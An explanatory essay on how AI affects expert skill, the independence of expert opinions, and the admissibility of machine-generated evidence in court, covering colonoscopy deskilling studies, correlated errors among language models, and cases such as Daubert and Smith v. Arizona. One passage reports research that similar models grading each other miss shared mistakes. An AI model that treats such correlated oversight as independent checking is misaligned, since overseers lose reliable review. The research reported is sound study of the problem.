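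Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. But their study was observational, and the clinics also became busier during it. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the period after AI was introduced, compared with 795 in the period before. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. They also had no comparison with clinics that had never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection fell there too.

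The fall was uneven. The rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, whose fall was small enough to be due to chance. Clinics that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to come down anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are too rare for a study of this size to show whether there was a real change.

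Pedersen and colleagues found no such fall in Norway. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was gone. This is reassuring, but the data are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as big as the Polish one. The Norwegian researchers also didn't count smaller polyps, which the Polish endoscopists may have been missing.

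The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish ones were switching between days with AI and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit how quickly the Polish doctors' performance fell, since doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but could easily get into the habit of waiting for the software to mark one.

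A longer study complicates this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it at a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates maintained them, even though AI was still used in the other rooms. However, endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that the research team included developers of the AI system and that none of the endoscopists were beginners.

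Together, these studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, but a temporary drop in attention remains plausible. A randomised trial could settle the question by giving AI to some endoscopists and not others and regularly testing both groups without it.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Experts who lose a skill may recover it with practice, but trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire it. Researchers can compare experienced endoscopists with their own past results, but they can only judge how AI affects trainees by comparing them with people who learned without it. Those people will become hard to find if everyone trains with AI.

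Rousse and Scapini illustrate the difference with Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain who had three months to build a system for analysing revenue in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote code that she couldn't have written. She caught its mistakes by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. For example, she noticed when it gave her figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for. She could do this because she had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting, whereas a beginner with the same chatbot might have accepted the wrong figures.

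Beginners may also get fewer chances to gain such experience. Rousse and Scapini cite research that found employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen most at the entry level, though economists dispute the cause. They propose an apprenticeship in which novices compare AI output with known examples, practise working out why it failed, and have experienced people explain what is wrong with it. They also want employers to protect some junior jobs for this purpose. Their argument relies on theory and a few cases from consulting, and they have not tested the apprenticeship.

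Experiments suggest that how learners use AI matters. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Developers with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

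Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast among nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. School mathematics is very different from radiology, and both experiments measured learning over a short time. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists did better with AI and no worse after it was removed, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

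### Which skills can experts safely give up?

Few people mind that accountants have become worse at mental arithmetic, because calculators are almost always right about sums and are easy to replace. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54 studies and found that using calculators did not hinder children's development of mathematical skills. Rousse and Scapini argue similarly that novice accountants don't have to do every reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree) by hand, but need enough training to sense when the AI's version is wrong.

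An expert can safely give up a skill if a tool does the job reliably and remains available, and if she doesn't need the skill for anything else, including checking the tool. Accountants don't need to do long division quickly, but they still need a rough sense of numbers to notice when they have typed an extra zero. Giving up a skill is also safer when the tool's failures are obvious. A broken calculator usually shows nothing, but when software misses a polyp, the screen looks the same as when there is no polyp.

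Finding polyps doesn't yet meet these conditions. The software sometimes misses them, and many clinics don't have it. It can also mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to look behind every fold of the bowel. If AI became so accurate that endoscopists' searching added nothing, they could let that skill go and concentrate on moving the camera. Until then, patients depend on endoscopists who can find the polyps the software misses.

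## If several experts consult the same AI, how many opinions are there?

A patient who doubts one doctor's ability can ask another. For much the same reason, courts hear experts from both sides and journals send papers to several reviewers. But if the experts in any of these cases all consulted the same AI, an outsider may learn little more from their agreement than from the AI's answer alone.

### Why agreement is evidence

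In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a group can be more reliable than its members. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as such a group grows if each judge is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

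If two of the three judges copy the third, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The difference is greater when all three agree. Independent judges are all correct 51.2 percent of the time and all wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so their unanimous verdicts are right about 98 percent of the time. With copying, a unanimous verdict is still right only 80 percent of the time, and an outsider who didn't know about the copying would be far too confident in it.

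Relying on one source can still be worthwhile if the source is good enough. Three judges who all repeat an AI that is right 95 percent of the time will do better than three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time. However, they will be unanimous even when the AI is wrong, so they will have no disagreement to alert them to the error.

### How many opinions is a group worth?

Most experts are neither fully independent nor exact copies of each other. When they give numerical estimates, such as the cost of repairing a roof, statisticians can calculate how many independent opinions the group is worth. Let r be the correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each expert's errors have a variance of σ², the average of n experts' estimates has an error variance of

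σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent experts' estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu credit this result to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The result assumes that all experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated.

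| Experts consulted | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can count as more than 2.

Experts were not independent before AI either, because they often have similar training and look at the same evidence. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of doctors have found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. These figures can't simply replace r in the formula, because they compare opinions rather than errors, and two accurate doctors will tend to agree even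 if their errors are unrelated. But r was probably already well above zero in many fields, and a shared AI could raise it further.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru does alone, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. To show why, Goldman compares how likely people are to believe a claim H when it is true and when it is false. If X is the guru's belief in H and Y is a follower's, the two beliefs together multiply the odds of H by

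P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H)

The first fraction is what the guru's opinion is worth, and the second is what the follower's agreement adds. If the follower always agrees, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction are both 1, so the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing.

David Coady objects that followers can be good at choosing whom to follow. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate this with his example of people who are poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If they all trust one forecaster, a stranger has more reason to trust that forecaster too. Coady applies the argument to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*,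 finds this persuasive.

Lackey also denies that dependent opinions are worthless. She gives some weight to agreement from followers who check that a source is reliable and watch for contrary evidence, but none to agreement from followers who merely parrot it, because she considers them irrational. She therefore sees no need for a separate rule that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by the way they strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have all used the same method. Barnett proposes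 that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

This test also explains what is right about Coady's objection. A doctor's choice of an AI can be evidence in its favour, but if the doctor is known to accept all its answers, the doctor's agreement with it about a particular scan is predictable. The doctor also may not have chosen the AI. If a hospital buys one system for 200 doctors, their use of it reflects one purchasing decision rather than 200 favourable assessments.

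### When several experts check the same answer

An expert who starts from the AI's answer still adds evidence if she would have rejected a wrong one. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but has a 50 percent chance of noticing and correcting any mistake. If Beth is right 80 percent of the time and Chad never changes a right answer, then in every 100 answers they agree on the 80 she gets right and 10 of the 20 she gets wrong, so the answers they share are right 89 percent of the time.

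When experts use AI, how much a group of them adds depends largely on each expert's catch rate. The radiologist in the earlier example, who caught 40 percent of the AI's errors and rejected 3 percent of its right answers, raised accuracy from 90 to 91.3 percent. The table shows how often the majority would be right in groups of equally accurate radiologists. The last column assumes that they all check the same AI's answer to a yes-or-no question without consulting each other, and that one radiologist noticing an error doesn't make the others more or less likely to notice it.

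| Radiologists | Majority right if their errors are unrelated | Majority right if all check the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| 11 | 99.99% | 92.5% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90.2% |

In the last column, the largest group does worse than a single radiologist. When the AI is wrong, each radiologist is right only 40 percent of the time, so by the jury theorem the majority of a larger group is more likely to endorse the error. The majority ends up hardly more accurate than the AI. If each radiologist caught more than half of the AI's errors, larger groups would eventually approach perfect accuracy.

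An outsider could learn more by counting the radiologists who disagree with the AI than by following the majority. Suppose seven out of ten accept its answer and three reject it. Each radiologist rejects only 3 percent of right answers, so three rejections would be very unusual if the answer were right but quite normal if it were wrong. The chance that the AI is right is only about 10 percent, even though most radiologists agree with it.

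These calculations are too optimistic if some errors are harder to spot than others. If all ten radiologists notice the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones, their ten endorsements are worth little more than one. Experts do tend to struggle with the same cases that AI systems get wrong, as the data on colorectal lesions showed.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

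Experts who use models from different companies may not have independent sources, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched one third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

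Using a different company's model reduced shared errors only modestly. When two models were both wrong, a pair from the same company gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often among the 71 models and about 7 points more often among the 349, holding the other measured factors constant. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

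Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They report that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, strengthens the trend. When one AI model grades another, the grader can mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake.

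These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent people would also choose the same one more than a third of the time. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error, which would affect the most accurate models most. But companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies with much more accurate ones, and if the trend has continued, the newer models' remaining errors may overlap even more.

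A second company's model still provides some evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated and they chose among wrong answers at random, 98 percent of the answers they agreed on would be right. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12 percent of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. They would then agree on the right answer for 72 percent of questions and on a wrong one for about 7 percent, so 91 percent of their shared answers would be right. The second model would still be worth consulting, but someone who assumed independence would expect about one in 50 shared answers to be wrong, when the real figure was one in 11.

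Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants, each interviewing the top quarter. Even when 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but for the others, applying to more employers would have helped less than it seemed to.

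### Does AI make people's judgments more alike?

People can ignore a model's answer, so similar models don't necessarily lead to similar human opinions. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly on average, but they were also more similar to each other.

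*The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (Balisagar, 2026) describes a 2025 study that compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. People's preferences on everyday questions varied widely, while the models' answers fell within a much narrower range. A narrower range does no harm if a question has one right answer and the models give it. It matters more for questions that are still open, because the range of experts' opinions is one of the few signs outsiders have of how uncertain the answer is.

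There is less evidence about experts, but the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that AI can lead them to make the same errors. When using AI, the readers tended to move together towards the right answer on normal mammograms, but towards the wrong one on cancers the AI had missed.

### Second opinions and peer review

Readers typically missed 29 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, and 61 percent when they used the AI. If two readers' misses were otherwise unrelated, both would miss about 8 percent of these cancers working alone (0.29²) and about 37 percent using the AI (0.61²). The AI may help both readers find other cancers. But a patient who asks for a second opinion is usually worried that the first doctor missed something, and if the software missed it too, a second doctor using the same software is less likely to find it.

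Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that two doctors' opinions can depend on each other in several ways. The doctors may have similar training, use the same test results, or have discussed the case. In experiments, laypeople often failed to see that sources who share evidence are partly repeating each other, though they seemed better at allowing for similar backgrounds. Patients may therefore have trouble recognising this kind of overlap even if both doctors say they used AI.

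Getting the same answer from an AI repeatedly is some evidence that the answer isn't random noise, just as a repeated reading is for a measuring device. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis from a chatbot ten times has learned that the answer is stable, but the chatbot could be making the same mistake every time.

In peer review, an editor usually treats reports from two reviewers as separate checks on a paper. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. This doesn't show how many reviewers relied on a model for their opinion, since some may have used it only to improve their writing. If both reviewers use the same model to look for flaws, the editor has fewer than two independent checks. And if the paper's authors used that model before submitting, they have probably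 already fixed the errors it can find, so reviewers who rely on it are unlikely to find the ones that remain.

### Opposing experts in court

Balisagar's article is about damages experts, who estimate how much money one party in a legal dispute has lost. Each side normally hires its own, and courts worry that experts will favour whoever is paying them. Balisagar worries that the two experts may also be swayed by the same AI. In his example, a company breaks a ten-year contract to supply oil and gas, and the loss depends on what the fuel would have sold for. A change of a few dollars per barrel can alter the claim by several hundred million dollars.

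Balisagar asked a language model what prices an expert should assume. It gave a competent answer that named the usual forecasting institutions. It mentioned the International Energy Agency's poor record of predicting the growth of renewable energy only when he asked for criticisms, and alternative methods for dealing with uncertain prices only after another prompt. Two researchers in a library will tend to overlook different things, but if two experts both stop at the model's first answer, they may have the same gaps, and then neither could challenge the other on them.

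Positively correlated errors could mislead a court, because two experts would seem closer to agreement while the midpoint of their estimates would be less accurate. Suppose each expert's price estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of $10 a barrel. If their errors are unrelated, the typical gap between the two estimates is about $14, and the midpoint has a typical error of about $7. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap shrinks to $10, but the midpoint's error grows to almost $9.

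Agreement between opposing experts is normally strong evidence, because each has a reason to attack the other's figures. If the defendant's expert accepts a price that hurts the defendant, a judge can reasonably assume the expert looked for a way to dispute it and found none. That inference is weaker if she accepted the price because her AI had also suggested it.

Balisagar acknowledges that nobody has measured whether AI narrows the range of expert evidence. Opposing experts also get different instructions and documents, and lawyers have a strong incentive to push the experts' estimates apart. Language models may widen some disagreements, since they tend to support the views that users express. The danger of narrowing is probably greatest for background assumptions that neither side thinks to question. Some of these assumptions already had a common source before AI, because the major energy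 forecasters rely on overlapping data and methods.

### When the AI learned from the experts

Experts sometimes cite an AI's agreement as support for their own view, but the AI may have learned that view from them. Suppose most textbooks recommend a treatment, and a language model trained on those textbooks recommends it too. A doctor who takes the model's answer as a second opinion is counting the textbooks twice. If she then publishes an article saying that AI supports the treatment, and developers train the next model on her article, the treatment will seem to have more support even though nobody has tested it on another patient.

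One of Barnett's examples shows how such a model can be reliable and still add nothing. Before answering a logic problem, Dawn asks three friends who have worked on it separately and adopts the most popular answer. She may well be right more often than any of them, but someone who already knows their three answers learns nothing from hers. In the same way, a model that accurately reports what most experts think is useful to a patient who hasn't read them, but it can't confirm that the experts are right.

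An AI's agreement with experts is worth more if it could have shown that they were wrong. A classifier trained to reproduce radiologists' readings will tend to learn their mistakes and miss any cancers they regularly overlook. If its developers instead label the scans using biopsy results and later diagnoses, it can learn to recognise some of the cancers that radiologists miss. A language model can also provide new evidence that a doctor can check for herself, by redoing a calculation or finding a study that contradicts the textbook.

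## What must expert or machine evidence show before a court admits it?

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence, which is whether a court will hear it at all, from its weight, which is how much it should count once heard. American judges are supposed to keep unreliable expert evidence from the jury, while English judges more often let the expert testify and then decide how much to believe. Both systems developed around human experts, who can answer questions about how they reached a conclusion.

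### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted to introduce evidence from an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court excluded it because the technique had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. Many American courts adopted general acceptance as their test, and several states, including New York, still use a version of it. A judge who applies *Frye* has to find out whether the relevant experts accept a technique, but doesn't have to understand it.

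The Supreme Court gave federal judges a harder job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, and that judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The Court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
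- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether it is generally accepted.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses. The Supreme Court found too wide a gap between such studies and the experts' conclusion, and held that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so (*ipse dixit*).

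*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended *Daubert* to engineers and others whose expertise is technical or comes from experience. A tyre analyst had looked at and felt a burst tyre, and concluded that a manufacturing defect had caused the failure, although the tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. The Court upheld the exclusion of his evidence and required experts to be as rigorous in court as people in their field are at work.

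Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, now requires anyone offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the "more likely than not" standard was added to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight rather than admissibility.

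### When the expert cannot explain the model

Suppose a patient sues a hospital for missing a tumour. Her expert witness, a radiologist, runs the old scan through an AI system, which puts the probability of cancer at 90 percent. The radiologist testifies that the tumour was visible at the time, but she can't say how the system reached that figure.

An expert's knowledge has to help the jury. If a radiologist only reads out a figure the software produced, the help comes from the software, and anyone could have read it out. She is more useful if the AI led her to a faint shadow on a scan that she can now point to and explain.

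The requirement of sufficient data covers more than the scan. A judge would also want to know which scans the developers used to train and test the system. The radiologist may not know, especially if the company keeps this secret.

Opaque software can do well on the *Daubert* reliability factors, which do not require an expert to set out every step. Anyone with enough scans and confirmed diagnoses can measure a diagnostic program's error rate without knowing how it works, then publish the results so that other researchers can repeat the test. The tyre analyst in *Kumho* could offer no comparable evidence that his method was reliable.

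The radiologist is most likely to fail on reliable application. She has to connect the system's average performance to this scan, which she can do if the tests included similar patients and the same type of scanner. If she can say only that the system is usually right, the gap between data and opinion that troubled the Court in *Joiner* remains, and her unsupported claim now rests partly on the machine's output. She may also be using the system to answer a question nobody has tested it on. The jury has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the tumour at the time, and a system can be excellent at detecting cancer without providing any evidence about that.

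A Delaware case shows that an expert must justify how he uses a tool as well as explain how it works. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, described in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), an expert used two commercial tools to estimate damages for eight patents. He couldn't explain how the first calculated its score for a patent's importance. He understood the second, which its maker billed as AI-powered, but he gave its input factors, such as the number of inventors, equal values without any reason to think they reflected a patent's worth. The court excluded his evidence based on both tools.

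Courts will have to decide how much explanation to demand. In an article excerpted in the same papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that an explanation should reasonably represent what the system did, make sense to its recipient, and contain enough detail to justify the output. They doubt that any expert could explain exactly how a generative AI system produced a finding. A court that insists on such an explanation will therefore exclude the evidence, but one that accepts good test results instead may admit it.

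Under *Kumho*, judges ask whether an expert is as rigorous in court as members of her profession are at work. A radiologist who testifies without checking the AI's answers falls short of that standard if her colleagues carefully check them at work, but she meets it if most of them have stopped checking. Judges who rely on the profession's standard will then admit less careful work unless they also look at error rates.

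### England's reliance on duty and weight

English law has put more emphasis on how experts should behave. The leading case is *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), in which insurers claimed that a ship's owners had deliberately run it aground and set it on fire. Mr Justice Cresswell thought the trial had run too long partly because some experts misunderstood their role, so he set out their duties. Experts should give the court their own unbiased opinion, whatever the pressures of the litigation. They should state their assumptions, mention facts that count against their view, and say when a question falls outside their expertise or when they lack enough data. They should also give the other side the calculations and measurements behind their reports.

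The civil procedure rules now state that an expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the client. Parties also need the court's permission to use an expert, so English judges do control what comes in. But in most civil cases the judge sits without a jury, and there is less point in excluding weak evidence when the same judge will weigh it. An American judge can refuse to admit an expert's bare assertion under *Joiner*. By contrast, in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court endorsed an earlier judge's remark that even an eminent scientist's bare assertion will normally carry little weight, because nobody can test it.

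Several of the *Ikarian Reefer* duties apply naturally to experts who use AI. A radiologist who cannot judge whether the software suits this patient should say that the question is outside her expertise, and she should hand over the software's output with the rest of her working. The duty of independence is less helpful because it means independence from the client, and a radiologist can be honest and neutral while repeating every mistake the AI makes.

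Leaving problems with evidence to be sorted out at trial works only if someone there can expose them. In 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. Courts then presumed that it was, unless there was evidence to the contrary. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted using evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The defendants could deny taking the money, but most had no way to find the faults in the software.

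In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, but later directions to criminal judges adopted many of the factors the Commission had suggested, such as the quality of the data and the margin of error.

### Relaying an absent analyst's findings

Experts have always relied on other people's work. Under Rule 703, an American expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. A doctor, for example, can rely on a colleague's notes without the colleague coming to court. The rule strictly limits what the expert may tell the jury about inadmissible material.

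The Constitution further limits prosecutors by giving defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs had left the laboratory by the time of trial. Another analyst, who had done none of the tests, testified from her notes and report and offered what he called his independent opinion. Arizona's courts had reasoned that her findings merely explained the basis of his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed, because her findings supported his opinion only if they were true, which meant the prosecution was offering them as true. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether the findings were also testimonial, which roughly means that she made them for use as evidence. If they were, the defendant had a right to cross-examine her.

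American courts disagree about how far *Smith* goes. According to Furman, most courts that have considered the question think *Smith* bars an expert from relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report, even if the expert never mentions the report to the jury. The committee has put off any change to Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

If the second analyst had relied on an AI system to identify the drugs, half of the reasoning in *Smith* would still apply, since the AI's answer would also support his opinion only if it were true. The other half would not, because no person made the statement he relied on. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement, and in *United States v. Washington* (2007) a federal appeals court held that the raw data from a machine that tested a blood sample were not statements by the technicians who ran it.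 A prosecutor could therefore avoid the problem in *Smith* by replacing the analyst with a machine, although the defendant would be no better able to challenge the result. People who label the samples or write the prompts may still be making statements, and *Smith* could apply to those.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argues that this leaves a gap. Hearsay rules exist because an absent person might be lying, mistaken, forgetful or unclear, and the jury can't tell which. Machines have comparable faults. A programmer may have designed a machine to mislead, its analysis may be wrong, or its output may be easy to misread. Roth suggests ways of testing a machine, such as access to the system before trial, disclosure of its earlier results, and testimony from the people who built it.

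Some of these tests are better than cross-examination. The defence could run the same sample through the AI a hundred times, or change one detail to see whether the answer changes, which would be impractical with a human witness. The defence would need the same version of the system, though, and the company may have withdrawn it by the time of the trial. Questioning a language model directly would be less useful, because its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer.

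The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead change the definition of hearsay, according to the abstract of his article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin thinks the existing rules work when an expert witness uses AI, because the expert has to show that it is reliable, but not when other witnesses rely on it. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although the officer generally couldn't repeat the same accusation from a passer-by. If AI statements counted as hearsay, courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

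This works for the police officer, but many hearsay exceptions depend on human motives. Courts admit what patients tell their doctors, for instance, because patients want the right treatment, and an AI has no such motive. Courts would probably rely on the general exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. They would then have to decide whether tests of the system provide those guarantees, much as they do under Rule 702. Rule 703 would still let experts rely on AI output where others in their field reasonably do so.

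### Testing DNA software

Courts have already spent years on a similar problem with DNA software. When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst may be unable to tell by eye who contributed. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unknown person contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if the suspect did not. The ratio depends on assumptions built into the program that calculates it, such as how often part of a person's DNA fails to show up in a damaged sample. Nobody can look up the correct ratio, so developers test their programs on mixtures made from known people's DNA.

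Two reputable DNA analysis programs can give different results on the same evidence. In 2016, New York prosecutors tried Oral Hillary for the murder of a boy. An analysis with TrueAllele had not linked him to DNA from under the boy's fingernails, but one with STRmix had. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

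A federal appeals court was more favourable to STRmix in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), overturning a decision to exclude the program's result, a ratio of 49 million for DNA on a gun. The court cited published research and a test in which about 1 percent of STRmix's comparisons with people known not to have contributed to a mixture wrongly suggested that they had, mostly with low ratios. That error rate is reassuring when police already suspect someone for other reasons, but if they ran the program on 10,000 innocent people, it would wrongly implicate about 100 of them.

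Testing doesn't find every flaw in a program. In another case in 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on Furman's committee, ordered New York City's laboratory to give the defence the source code of its own DNA program. The defence's expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations and that users might not know it had done so. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code over its developer's objection that the code was a trade secret. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a reviewer eight and a half working years to read at ten lines an hour.

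These disputes are only a partial guide to newer AI. Experts wrote the rules in TrueAllele and STRmix, and other experts can read and criticise them. A neural network's answers depend on numbers learned from data, so the defence would learn little from reading its code and much more from running its own tests on the system.

### The rise and stall of Rule 707

*Daubert* and Rule 702 apply to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid them by not calling an expert. Furman's committee worried about cases in which a technician feeds a photograph into facial recognition software and reports the result without knowing how the software works. That result would be machine-generated evidence, meaning a computer system's output offered in court to prove that its content is true, and there would be no expert to question about it.

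*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the text of proposed Rule 707. When Rule 702 would apply to a conclusion offered by a witness, a court could admit the same conclusion from a machine only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule would exempt "the output of simple scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

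Of the 59 written comments that arrived in time, three supported proposed Rule 707 without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. According to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because it believed parties should not be able to use AI to get around safeguards that apply to human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

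In a letter included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Justice Department called Rule 707 "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem". It argued that Rule 702 already covers any output that needs an expert, and that Rule 707 would not apply to the rest. The department feared that lawyers would use the rule to challenge security footage, phone records and hospital monitors, which courts routinely admit without an expert. It also saw no sensible way to adapt the disclosure rules to machines, which have no CV to disclose.

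The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected to the wording because it doubted that courts would apply the rule only to machines that do something like human thinking. It noted that the committee had given a mercury thermometer as an example of a simple instrument, though a thermometer hardly generates evidence the way Google Maps does. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Like other critics, the foundation feared that the rule would show parties how to get an AI's opinion admitted without an expert.

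The department is right that the problem seems rare so far, but its argument from Rule 702 overlooks the technician who reports what a screen displayed. That testimony isn't obviously an opinion, expert or otherwise, so it may not trigger Rule 702 at all. Federal defenders told the committee that they were already seeing such evidence. They distinguished software that merely copies a phone's contents from software that analyses them to work out, for example, who the owner's key contacts were.

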